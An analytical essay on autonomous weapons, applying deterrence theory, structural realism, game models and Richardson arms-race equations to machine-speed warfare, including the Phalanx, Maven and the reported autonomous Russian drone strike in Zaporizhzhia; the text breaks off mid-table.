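# Autonomous Weapons, the Offence-Defence Balance and Deterrence at Machine Speed

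## Autonomous weapons, machine speed and the basic ideas of deterrence

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Navies have carried simple ones since about 1980, mostly guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and Russia and Ukraine are now testing much cheaper ones on small drones. Scholars of international relations have long argued over why states arm against each other, when attacking is more advantageous than defending, and how one state can keep another from attacking. In most of this work, they assumed that people would order each attack and have at least a little time to reconsider. Autonomous weapons cast doubt on that assumption and on some of the conclusions scholars drew from it.

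### What counts as autonomous

The most useful definition comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which defines an autonomous weapon by its ability, after someone has switched it on, to "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". "Engage" here means attack. The directive dates from 2012, and the current version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The quoted wording appears in *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

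That text may soon change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. No replacement seems to have come out by early December, so the 2023 wording is presumably still current.

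The definition depends on what people still have to do after they switch the weapon on, not on its hardware. UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls* records Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross using almost the same words at a press briefing in August 2026. International forums have no agreed definition, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes, but the core is less contested than that suggests, and the odd cases are at the edges. The Pentagon leaves mines out of its policy, for example, although a mine also goes off without anyone choosing the victim. The Pentagon also counts a weapon with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode as autonomous, whichever mode the crew prefers.

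Specialists usually sort these weapons by a person's role in the "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person has picked the target or approved the attack. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous, and they include missiles that home in on the one aircraft a pilot chose. With a human on the loop, which the Pentagon calls operator-supervised, the weapon attacks unless a supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in once the weapon is running. Writers routinely confuse these categories, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complains.

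US Department of Defense policy does not require a human in the loop, but it does require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could satisfy this rule by deciding to switch a weapon on in a particular place for a particular hour, without ever seeing the targets it attacks. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. In War on the Rocks, a former official whose office rewrote the department's directive on these weapons describes two myths: many people inside the Pentagon believed that the original directive banned autonomous weapons, while campaigners outside suspected a secret stockpile of them.

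### A supervisor with five seconds

A weapon can have a human on the loop and still do almost everything itself. One example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided, six-barrelled gun that serves as the last defence against missiles on American and allied warships. In its automatic mode it searches the sky, tracks objects, computes which of them threaten the ship, fires, and checks whether it hit, while a sailor at a console can stop it.

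An anti-ship missile flying just below the speed of sound covers about 300 metres every second. If the gun opens fire at 1,500 metres, the missile is five seconds from the hull, or less than two if it flies three times as fast. The gun's radar picks up the missile somewhat earlier, which gives the sailor a little more warning, but in that time the sailor must notice the track, suspect that it might be a friendly aircraft, find some evidence either way, and reach the switch. The penalties for error are also lopsided, because a sailor who wrongly stops the gun may lose the ship. In May 1987 the frigate USS Stark had its Phalanx on standby when two Iraqi missiles struck, killing 37 sailors.

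The sailor therefore has very little influence over any single shot. The human decision that mattered came earlier, when someone switched the gun to automatic mode in these waters with this much air traffic nearby. US policy is largely consistent with this view. The Department of Defense waives its senior review for operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks" (a saturation attack sends more missiles at once than the defender can handle), provided that they fire at objects and not at people. The lighter procedure therefore applies when the supervisor has the least time to act. This seems reasonable for a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea, since little else flies straight at a warship at 300 metres a second, but it would be much harder to justify for a weapon that searches for and attacks vehicles on a road.

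An *unsupervised force* is one whose weapons are operating with no person able to stop an individual attack in time. The weapons may act too quickly for anyone to intervene, or they may be out of contact. A drone with no radio link cannot be recalled even if it takes ten minutes to choose a target.

### Travel speed, decision speed and campaign speed

People who say that war is getting faster may mean different kinds of speed. Travel speed is how fast a weapon moves. Decision speed is how quickly the weapon goes from sensing something to attacking it. Campaign speed is how quickly a whole force works through its targets, day after day.

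Flight speed, decision speed and campaign speed can vary independently. An intercontinental ballistic missile travels at around seven kilometres a second, but its decision speed is very low because people chose its target long in advance and a national leader has to order the launch. A small propeller drone flies slowly, but its onboard computer may recognise a fuel tank and steer the drone into it before an operator could have made sense of the picture. Campaign speed can rise without any autonomous weapons if staff officers draw up target lists faster.

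*Machine speed* refers only to decision speed, meaning a pace of sensing, deciding and acting too fast for a person to review each action. Travel speed affects it indirectly, because one side's fast missile can push the other side into automating its defence. The Phalanx, for example, has only seconds to decide before the missile arrives. The two kinds of speed call for different remedies. Moving a base 500 kilometres back gives its defenders more time against a fast missile, but it doesn't help a supervisor whose drones are already in contact with the enemy's, with each side's software reacting to the other's within a second.

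### Software that proposes targets

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 is a good example of a fast campaign without autonomous weapons. US forces used Maven, Palantir software that combines intelligence feeds and helps staff find targets. Newsweek (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, whose AI model Maven reportedly ran at the time, said a human makes the final decision. If so, Maven is not an autonomous weapon by definition, because a person decides whether to act on the software's proposals.

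Many officers can work in parallel, so the 86-second figure does not measure how long anyone spent on a given target. It does suggest how an approval step could gradually become like the Phalanx sailor's, where a person is present but has little chance to find a reason to object.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, who wrote the CSIS paper, want to change the definition itself. They think the choice of what to strike is moving from the drone to the software that commands many drones, and they expect such software to select and attack targets without an operator before long. They would therefore count any software agent that can do this as an autonomous weapon, whether it runs in a munition or on a server. Just Security favours tightening the existing categories instead. The practical difference may be modest, because the current test already depends on what people do. Maven is not an autonomous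 weapon under that test, but an army could make it part of one with a software update that removed the approval step and connected its output to launchers. The combination would then select and engage targets without an operator.

### What armies had in the field at the end of 2026

The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) lists anti-missile systems on warships as fully autonomous weapons already in service. Weapons in the land war in Ukraine are harder to classify. CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, but a strike with one small drone, flown by a pilot who watches through its camera, typically takes a team of three to six people. Both armies use only a narrow form of autonomy at scale, in which an operator picks the target and machine vision then keeps the drone locked on to it for the last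 stretch. Under the Pentagon's categories, such a drone is semi-autonomous.

On 6 July 2026 something different seems to have happened. Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone responsible, a cheap model called the Molniya, was fully autonomous. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) sets out the evidence, which Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators took from wreckage:

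- The drones carried cameras but no antennas for talking to an operator. About six flew together, and none of them transmitted a radio signal.
- Each had an Nvidia minicomputer inside, a part that costs a few hundred dollars. It is not on sale in Russia but is available through resellers, as Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, points out.
- The computer from the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted. The experts found terrain images that could keep it on course, and code that, by their account, showed what kinds of target its makers had trained it to recognise.

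In their reconstruction, an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and the drone picks the exact object to hit, such as a propane tank, when it arrives.

The missing antenna alone does not show that the drone was autonomous. A cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates may also lack an operator link, but it doesn't count as autonomous because people chose its target. The case for autonomy rests on the recognition code, and for that the public is relying on experts from one side of the war. The Times reporters photographed Nvidia modules in two other wrecks, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. However, Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the deaths, and *Guided Bomb Attack on Zaporizhzhia Enterprise, 2 Dead, 17 Injured* (Savić, 2026) mentioned AI-enabled attack drones in the region three days before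 the strike. A day after the Times report, UN Geneva still described accounts of fully autonomous drones on the battlefield as "unconfirmed". On this evidence, it seems right to call the drone's autonomy "probable".

How much the drone selected is also debatable, because people chose the petrol station and the drone chose the tank. The Pentagon treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the individual target or a specific group of targets, and a strict reader could count a petrol station as such a group. The more natural reading is that the drone made the final choice of what to hit. On either reading, the drone was unsupervised and nobody could overrule its choice.

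The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes these deaths as the first of their kind on record. In the same week, experts cited by Al-Monitor (2026) said nobody had confirmed that a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted humans. The two reports are compatible because the drone killed people without having aimed at them. According to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), it was apparently built to look for objects, and it hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, spraying fragments.

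Ukraine and Russia have both continued testing. In Russian-annexed Crimea, Ukraine has been trying out systems that select their own targets, and no deaths had been reported as of August. On 2 December, Russian forces struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, though "autonomous guidance" may only mean navigating without satellites, and it is unclear which kind of drone Russia used that day.

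Loose wording about autonomy makes the subject harder to follow. CSIS says that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, but a few pages later it says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The first statement sets a very demanding standard, under which a drone must take a goal and work out its own route, target and method of attack. A Molniya drone that can tell a propane tank from a wall falls far short of that. But a weapon can meet the definition of an autonomous weapon with much less, and a computer costing a few hundred dollars may be enough.

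### The vocabulary of deterrence

The arguments about what such weapons do to relations between states use a handful of terms, most of them from the early nuclear age.

In this literature, *anarchy* means the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce agreements. It does not imply chaos. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons left on its soil by the Soviet Union, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022, and no higher authority could enforce it or protect Ukraine. Realist theories of international politics start from anarchy.

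Under anarchy, states can face a *security dilemma*, in which what one state does to protect itself makes others less secure. Suppose a state posts armed drones along its border to stop raids. Its neighbour cannot be sure that the drones will stay there, so it buys more drones of its own. The first state now faces a bigger threat than the raids, even if both governments wanted only safety.

*Deterrence* is persuading an opponent not to act, either by threatening punishment or by making success unlikely. A little algebra keeps the two apart. Say an attacker would gain *G* from a successful attack and puts the chance of success at *p*. It expects retaliation with probability *q*, at a cost *C*. If staying at peace is worth zero, the attack looks worthwhile only when

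*pG > qC*

Deterrence by denial lowers *p*. During the Cold War, Switzerland rigged its bridges and tunnels with explosives so that an invader would expect to advance slowly, with little chance of a quick victory. Deterrence by punishment raises the right-hand side. The United States could not stop a large Soviet missile attack, but it could threaten to destroy Soviet cities in return.

Two terms in the formula need scrutiny. The first is *q*, because even a terrible threat counts for little if the opponent doubts that anyone will carry it out. The second is the zero assigned to waiting. A government that expects an attack tomorrow does not get zero by waiting, and it may strike today even though it would much prefer peace. Deterrence also requires a promise that the formula leaves implicit, that the punishment will not come if the opponent holds back, because an opponent who expects to suffer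 either way has no reason for restraint.

*Compellence*, a word the economist Thomas Schelling coined, is the use of threats to make an opponent do something, such as withdraw or disarm. In October 1962 the United States blockaded Cuba and threatened further military action to get Soviet missiles off the island. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence because a state that gives in to it has to back down in public, whereas a state that gives in to deterrence can claim it never meant to attack. Compellence also needs a deadline, while a deterrent threat can remain in place for decades without being carried out.

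A country has a *second-strike capability* if its forces can survive an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Britain keeps at least one submarine with nuclear missiles hidden at sea at all times for this purpose. An enemy that destroyed every British base on land would still face retaliation from the submarine. The crew must also be able to learn that an attack has happened, and must have orders, given before or after it, on how to respond.

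## Why structural realists expect states to automate their weapons

Structural realism, or neorealism, holds that anarchy and the distribution of power drive competition between states more than the states' character does. Its best-known versions are by two American political scientists, Kenneth Waltz in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) and John Mearsheimer in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Neither built his theory for autonomous weapons, but adding one premise to either theory, that such weapons win fights, leads to the prediction that rival states will hand decisions to machines even if all of them would rather not.

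### Waltz on imitation and balancing

Waltz assumed that states want at least to survive and that no higher authority will ensure that they do. He took the rest of the argument from economics. Nobody orders a firm in a competitive market to cut its costs, but a firm with high costs loses money and may have to close, so eventually most of the remaining firms are ones that cut their costs. Waltz thought anarchy affects states in a similar way. States that look after themselves less well than their rivals get hurt, and the others learn from it. Leaders don't have to be especially clever, because they can copy successful states without quite knowing why their methods work.

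Waltz expected states to balance against a powerful rival, either through what he later called their "own internal efforts" (Waltz, 2000), such as arming, or through alliances. He also expected rival armies to come to resemble each other, because states imitate the best methods of the day rather than risk doing without them. Europe after Prussia's victories over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71 fits this well. Prussia had won with mass conscription, railways and a general staff that planned wars in peacetime, and by 1874 Austria-Hungary, France and Russia had all adopted some form of universal conscription. Britain, which had the Channel to protect it, kept a volunteer army and had no proper general staff until the 1900s.

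The comparison with markets is imperfect, though, because states disappear far less often than firms go bankrupt, and conquest has eliminated very few states since 1945. A government can keep an outdated army for decades and survive. If states imitate each other anyway, it is presumably because their officers worry about what they see in other countries' wars, and they can draw the wrong lesson from it.

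### Mearsheimer's five assumptions

Waltz was a *defensive realist*, who expected states to seek enough power to be secure. Mearsheimer is an *offensive realist*, who expects great powers to seek as much power as they can get. He reaches that conclusion from five assumptions, and he restated them in The National Interest's *Can China Rise Peacefully?*:

1. States are the main actors in international politics, and no higher authority stands above them.
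2. Every state has some capacity to attack others.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions.
4. Survival is every state's most important goal.
5. States are rational, in the sense that they think about how to survive, though they may miscalculate.

None of these alone makes a state aggressive. Suppose a state has a peaceful neighbour with a good army. The state cannot be sure that the neighbour is as peaceful as it looks, and it knows even less about the government that will be in charge there in twenty years. If things go wrong, nobody will come to help. So it wants more power than the neighbour, but it cannot work out how much more would be enough, since that depends on how strong the neighbour and its possible allies become. Guessing too low could be fatal, so the safest position is to be the strongest state by a wide margin, and ideally to dominate the region. (Mearsheimer thinks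 oceans make it practically impossible to dominate the world.) A great power following this reasoning will often wait, because attacking at a bad moment makes it weaker, but it won't decide that it has enough power.

Waltz did not accept the last part of that argument. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), he wrote that states run risks from having too much power as well as too little. A state that grows very strong frightens others into combining against it. *The Best Defense*, a review of Mearsheimer's book in *The National Interest*, describes the dispute as being over whether states "satisfice", the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling for what is good enough.

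The two also differ on who introduces a new weapon first, which matters for a weapon that few armies have fielded. If armies only copied each other, nobody would introduce anything new. In Mearsheimer's theory, great powers also innovate, because they are always looking for an advantage that a rival has not thought of. He has not softened the theory since. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, a summary in India's World of his 2026 article of the same name, quotes him as writing that states in anarchy "have no choice but to compete".

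### From copying to delegating

The argument for autonomous weapons combines these ideas with a claim about combat:

1. States want to survive, and no one protects them. Both theorists assume this.
2. A state that fights less effectively than its rivals is likely to suffer for it. This is Waltz's point.
3. No state can be sure that a rival will hold back. This is Mearsheimer's.
4. In at least some kinds of fighting, a weapon that attacks without waiting for a person beats one that waits. Neither theorist's argument includes this claim. It comes from later writers and officials.
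5. A state that keeps humans in the loop when its rival does not therefore risks defeat, so each state delegates, even if all of them would prefer a world in which nobody did.

A small model makes the conclusion easier to check. Two rivals each decide whether to keep humans in the loop. Winning the fights between them is worth *V*. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time, and a state that delegates alone raises its chance of winning by *a*. Delegating also costs a state *r*, which covers accidents, attacks on its own troops, legal trouble and disgrace. Each state then gets:

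| | Rival keeps humans in the loop | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **State keeps humans in the loop** | *V*/2 | (½ − *a*)*V* |
| **State delegates** | (½ + *a*)*V* − *r* | *V*/2 − *r* |

Delegating changes a state's result by *aV* − *r* whatever its rival does, so a state should delegate if *aV* is larger than *r*. With *V* = 100, *a* = 0.1 and *r* = 4, two states that keep humans in the loop get 50 each. Either could get 56 by delegating alone, which would leave the other with 40. So both delegate, and each gets 46. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best choice leaves both worse off. If *r* were 12, both would keep humans in the loop even without a treaty, so anarchy alone is not enough to predict that states will automate their weapons.

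In the first case, both states would gain from an agreement to hold back, but no one could enforce it, and each state would find it hard to tell whether the other was keeping it. Sauer (2016) points out in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* that the difference between a supervised weapon and a fully autonomous one may eventually come down to a software switch. Mearsheimer's states, which already do not know what their rivals intend, may therefore also not know whether their rivals' weapons are currently under human supervision.

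### Robert Work's version

Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, described the same problem at a Washington Post event on 30 March 2016. He said that the United States would not let a machine make a lethal decision, and that it would delegate authority only in "things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber and electronic warfare. But he added that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete. He admitted that the Pentagon had not fully figured that out. In the Defense Department's own news story on the event, *Work: Great-Power Competition Aims for Deterrence, Not War*, Pellerin (2016) quoted the promise but not the worry about competitors.

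Work also thought that authoritarian regimes might delegate first. According to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*, he believed they might like weapons that act alone because such weapons keep the power to act in the hands of a few leaders, whereas American forces rely heavily on the judgement of their troops. Structural realists try to avoid explanations like this, which depend on a state's internal character. The realist part of Work's reasoning is that once a rival has delegated, for whatever reason, the United States has to reconsider its own rule.

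In October of the same year Work sounded firmer. *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'* (Perlongo, 2016) quotes him telling the New York Times that "there will always be a man in the loop" for decisions over life and death. A structural realist would accept that Work was sincere but doubt that the promise could outlast a serious military disadvantage. The exception he had made in March, for whatever happens faster than people can react, is also likely to grow. If rivals speed up the fighting, more of it will fall under the exception without any change in policy.

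Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that Work had put it more bluntly. Work asked how the United States would respond if its competitors went "to Terminators" and "their decisions are bad, but they're faster". In the model, *a* can be positive even when the machine chooses targets worse than a person would, as long as its speed more than makes up for the mistakes, so states could copy a weapon that everyone agrees chooses targets badly.

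### What nuclear weapons do to the argument

Waltz and Mearsheimer disagree about *V*, at least between states with nuclear weapons. *The normative problem of nuclear war in the thought of Kenneth Waltz* (Craig, 2025) traces how Waltz came to believe that a secure nuclear arsenal makes its owner safe. Waltz thought that in a crisis between nuclear powers, leaders stop calculating advantages and ask only how to get out of it. He said that only an idiot would fail to see this, and that it was as true of small dictatorships as of large democracies. Since no one will try to conquer a state that can retaliate, nuclear states should be able to avoid intense arms races.

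On this view a lead in autonomous weapons is worth having, but its value is limited. Even if a rival's swarm beat the British army, Britain's hidden submarine would still be at sea, and the rival would know it. *V* is therefore small, and a fairly modest *r* would be enough to keep humans in the loop.

Mearsheimer's theory, by contrast, implies that great powers will look for ways out of a nuclear stalemate, because they gain by being stronger than their rivals, and that they will go on competing with conventional forces in the meantime. Mearsheimer himself has been less consistent. Craig shows him siding with Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argue that nuclear superiority is still worth pursuing, and saying a few months later that nobody "in his or her right mind" would risk nuclear Armageddon. Craig suspects that Mearsheimer avoids relying on mutual deterrence because it would leave his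 theory with little to explain after 1945.

An offensive realist can expect states to automate their weapons without believing that anyone can win a nuclear war, as long as nuclear powers keep fighting below the nuclear level. According to the *stability-instability paradox*, two sides that are confident neither will use nuclear weapons may feel freer to fight with everything else. Park, in *Nuclear Opportunism*, thinks that the wars of 2025 show an aggressive form of this paradox. India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days that May, and better drones are very useful in that kind of fighting.

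Waltz's reassurance applies to fewer cases than he tended to admit. It does not cover wars against states without nuclear weapons, such as Russia's war in Ukraine, where much of the current testing of autonomous weapons takes place. It also depends on nuclear arsenals staying secure. Sauer warns that swarms, which are hard to detect, could make surprise attacks on nuclear forces or their command systems easier. If so, nuclear states would have a strong reason, by Waltz's own reasoning, to care about autonomous weapons, because their safety would depend on stopping these weapons.

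### Do autonomous weapons win?

The prediction depends on *a* being above zero, and the evidence for that is thin. The best general argument is that autonomy removes the need for a radio link, which an enemy can jam or use to find the operator, and which always adds some delay. Sauer counts this as a tactical advantage. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) adds that an autonomous aircraft might be better at avoiding air defences or beating an opponent in the air, though this was a forecast.

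Removing people also removes a check on mistakes. Sauer notes that armies have a selfish reason to keep humans involved, because fast-acting weapons could kill many people on their own side before anyone noticed. Something similar happened on a small scale in Iraq in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries, which can work largely automatically, shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen.

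Evidence from Ukraine is inconclusive, because people still fly most of the drones there. Jamming gives both armies a good reason to let drones finish an attack alone, but it has also led them to fly drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam and which leaves the pilot in control. Delegation is therefore only one answer to jamming, although the cable limits range and can snag or break. There seems to be no public comparison of how autonomous and piloted drones perform under the same conditions. Which performs better probably varies by task, since a person cannot do the Phalanx's job but may well be better at telling a tank from a tractor.

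Realists can reply that governments don't wait for proof. Scharre says that militaries never really know what works until they fight a war, and a state that fears for its survival will want some insurance. That seems right, but a state can insure itself without delegating anything. It can write and test the software but leave it switched off. So uncertainty about *a* is a good reason to expect states to prepare for autonomous weapons, but a weaker reason to expect states to use them.

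### What Waltz declined to predict

Waltz's theory implies that, if delegation works, the armies of serious rivals will tend to converge on it over time and those that hold out will be worse off. It does not imply that a particular state will delegate by a particular date. Waltz would have objected to anyone using it to forecast a Pentagon decision. He insisted that a theory of international politics is not a theory of foreign policy, much as a theory of markets does not predict what a particular firm will do next year. Craig quotes him as wanting only to explain why "the range of expected outcomes falls within certain limits".

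A prediction this loose is hard to refute. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, criticised Waltz for rejecting the assumption that states are rational. As Craig explains, Waltz could treat every state that started a foolish war as a reckless exception, so such wars never counted against his theory. A defender of Waltz could also treat a state that refused to automate as an exception. Because Mearsheimer assumes that states are rational, he can predict that a great power will delegate once *aV* exceeds *r*. That prediction could be proved wrong, which makes his version more useful to test.

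A rational state that feels threatened doesn't have to copy the threat. At the same event in 2016, Work said that the United States would not try to match its competitors "tank for tank, airplane for airplane", but would offset their strengths with different ones. A state facing autonomous drones could likewise buy jammers, decoys and more artillery, or find an ally. All of these responses count as balancing in Waltz's sense, but only some are imitation. A realist could answer that offsets stop working when the rival's advantage is speed. That is convincing for missile defence, where only a machine can react fast enough, but much less so for a land war in which both sides spend months dug in.

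### Cost and organisation

Waltz's argument also does not explain why some states adopt a new weapon in five years and others take fifty. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, tried to explain this in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). In his *adoption-capacity theory*, the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers required a lot of both, so only a few navies mastered them. Suicide bombing costs very little, but a group has to change how it recruits and plans. Older groups with settled habits, such as the Provisional IRA, never took it up.

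Money should not be much of an obstacle to simple autonomous weapons. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was a cheap civilian part. Reorganising may be harder, because an army has to collect images of enemy vehicles, retrain its software as the enemy changes its camouflage, and give influence to programmers in a service that has always promoted pilots and tank commanders. E-International Relations' *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, a student essay, reports that Horowitz concluded in 2020 that commercial technology will help smaller powers more than major ones, because it is easy to get and because major powers have more old procedures to overhaul.

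In the model, *r* then differs from state to state, and some will find it worth delegating long before others. Realists can fairly reply that Waltz had slow adoption in mind when he wrote that states which do less well will suffer. They can even point to some imitation of organisation, since Ukraine set up a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in 2024 and Russia announced plans for its own before the end of that year. But realists who reply this way concede most of Horowitz's argument. Governments mainly want to know who will have these weapons and when, and for that they need his theory more than Waltz's. If smaller powers do benefit most, a theory about great powers may also be about the wrong states.

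### Norms

Constructivists dispute an earlier step in the argument. They hold that shared ideas shape what states want and whom they fear, so anarchy need not lead to competition. The United States does not fear British drones, although Britain could in principle attack it. On this view, *r* can also change. If enough people come to regard killing by machine as shameful, *r* rises, and states may stop thinking of such weapons as an option.

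Sauer saw the beginnings of this in 2016, when fourteen countries had called for a ban and no government was vigorously defending autonomous weapons. He hoped that a growing taboo could lead to a treaty, as with blinding lasers, which states banned before any army had used them widely. But he conceded that autonomous weapons matter far more militarily than blinding lasers, so the precedent is a limited guide.

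Realists would say this concession supports their view that norms only restrain states from using weapons of little value. The history of the machine gun offers them some support. Lin-Greenberg, in *Emerging Technology + International Security*, describes how the gun offended European ideas of the gentleman soldier. Armies first used it in colonial wars, against people they were readier to dehumanise, and fully accepted it only in the First World War. A more recent case is stronger. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared an invasion, though they had been among its respectable members.

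Poison gas is a better case for the constructivists, who credit the norm against using it. Germany did not use gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, even when it was losing and had large stocks of nerve agent that its enemies lacked. Realists usually explain this by fear of retaliation, since the Allies also had plenty of gas. Both explanations are probably partly true, but neither applies easily to autonomous weapons. Soldiers quickly know when they have been gassed, so an army that broke the norm could expect disgrace and retaliation with gas. An army that let its drones attack without human approval for an afternoon might escape both, because the attacks would look to the enemy much like those of the day before.

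## Whether states are racing to build autonomous weapons

In an arms race, rivals build up their forces much faster than usual, and each side buys more because the other does. The last condition separates a race from ordinary modernisation. Between the world wars the British army replaced nearly all its horses with lorries, and it would probably have done so whoever its enemies were. The naval competition between Britain and Germany before 1914 was an arms race. In 1909 Britain ordered eight dreadnoughts, the big-gun warships of the day, instead of the four its government had first planned, largely because it feared that Germany was building them faster than it admitted.

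Two states are racing only if each would buy fewer weapons if the other did, and nobody can observe that directly. Both may buy more drones in the same year simply because drones have become cheap, so rising budgets don't prove a race. The realist argument that rivals copy whatever wins fights doesn't by itself imply a race either, since they could copy each other at an ordinary pace over thirty years.

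### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War, worked out the classic model of an arms race in the decades that followed. It has two equations:

*dx/dt = ky − ax + g*

*dy/dt = lx − by + h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two states' levels of arms, usually measured in money, and *dx/dt* is how fast the first state's level is rising. The coefficient *k* is how strongly the first state reacts to its rival's arms. The coefficient *a* is its fatigue, or how strongly the cost of its existing arms slows further buildup. The constant *g* covers every motive that does not depend on the rival's current arms, such as an old territorial claim or a navy minister's ambition. For the second state, *l*, *b* and *h* play the same roles.

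Suppose the second state adds one unit of arms and keeps it. The first state responds until its own level has risen by *k/a*, and the second state then adds *l/b* for each unit of that rise. After one full round, the original unit has therefore led to a further *kl/ab* units. The build-up levels off if *ab* is larger than *kl*, because each round is smaller than the last, but if *kl* is larger the rounds get bigger and the arms keep growing.

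A small increase in how strongly each state reacts to the other can turn a build-up that levels off into one that accelerates. Suppose *a* = *b* = 0.6 and *g* = *h* = 1, with time in years. If *k* = *l* = 0.5, then *ab* is 0.36 and *kl* is 0.25, and both states settle at 10. If *k* and *l* rise to 0.7, *kl* is 0.49, and each state goes from 10 to 23 within five years and keeps accelerating. If only one state reacts strongly, the other's weak reaction can still limit the build-up, as when *k* = 0.9 and *l* = 0.3, which makes *kl* only 0.27.

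In these terms, modernisation is a rise in *g* or *h*, while a race requires *k* and *l* to be well above zero. It is hard to tell from a few years of growth which is happening, or whether the growth will stop. In the stable case above, two states that start at 2 more than double their arms in the first five years, although their arms eventually level off at 10. Autonomous weapons are hard to judge for this reason, because nearly every state is starting from a low level.

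Richardson did not think states had to behave like this. He said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think.

### A simulation of a hegemon and a rising state

*Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024) adapts a computer version of Richardson's equations to autonomous systems. Wilmes and van Waas both worked at TNO, a Dutch institute for applied research. Their model has a hegemon, which begins with the larger economy and the better systems, and a rising state whose economy grows faster. Each state estimates the other's autonomous force, around 25 per cent too high or too low, then decides how large a margin of superiority it wants and orders systems to match. Deliveries take time and old systems wear out, while artificial intelligence (AI) improves at a rate that neither state affects.

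The hegemon also has stricter ethical standards. In the model, this means it needs more people to operate each system and trains them for longer.

Wilmes and van Waas ran the model 5,000 times. Each run simulated 30 years with a different combination of assumptions. They counted a run as an arms race if either state's defence spending rose by more than 50 per cent in five years, which is about 8.4 per cent a year. The winner was the state with the more effective autonomous force at the end of the run, measured as the number of systems multiplied by their average effectiveness.

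| Policy | Runs with a race | Hegemon wins after a race | Hegemon wins without a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% | 50% |
| Both cap autonomy | 29% | 12% | 49% |
| Hegemon hinders its rival | 10% | 87% | 85% |
| Each hinders the other | 0% | – | 97% |

Wilmes and van Waas found that about 40 per cent of runs led to arms races, although they write in their abstract that most did. In about four-fifths of those races, both states' spending passed the threshold. Races were more likely when the states reacted quickly to each other, much as one would expect from a high *k* and *l*, and when the rising state could build high-quality systems. The worst races occurred when the rising state matched or overtook the hegemon in quality.

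The 40 per cent figure depends on the ranges that Wilmes and van Waas chose for their assumptions, and is not the probability that real states will race. They concede that some combinations of these assumptions are unrealistic, and they left out war, diplomacy, trade and every other country. The comparison between policies is more useful, though it also needs some care.

The cap limits both states to weapons that act only after a person approves. It cuts the number of races by more than a quarter, but the hegemon loses most of those that remain. With quality capped, the two sides compete on quantity, and the hegemon needs more people for every system it adds. Wilmes and van Waas suggest that a cap may be counterproductive because pushing states from quality to quantity makes races worse. But their own table shows fewer races under the cap, so it is counterproductive mainly for a hegemon that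 wants to win.

The simulation's good results for hindering a rival are less impressive than they look, because the model leaves out the cost of the methods, the chance that they fail, and the rival's anger. The methods include export controls on chips and sensors, luring scientists away or assassinating them, and campaigns to turn the rival's public against "killer robots". It is hard to believe that two states killing each other's scientists would become less hostile. The finding that the hegemon loses the race if it keeps humans in control of its weapons follows fairly directly from the assumption that human control requires more staff per weapon. The simulation does not test whether supervised weapons fight worse.

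### When restraint pays

In the earlier model of two states deciding whether to delegate, delegating was worth the same to a state whatever its rival did, but in practice its value may depend on the rival's choice. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state and mutual deployment 2, while a state that restrains itself when its rival deploys gets 1. The outcome then depends on what a state gets by deploying alone.

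| | Rival restrains | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 3 | 1 |
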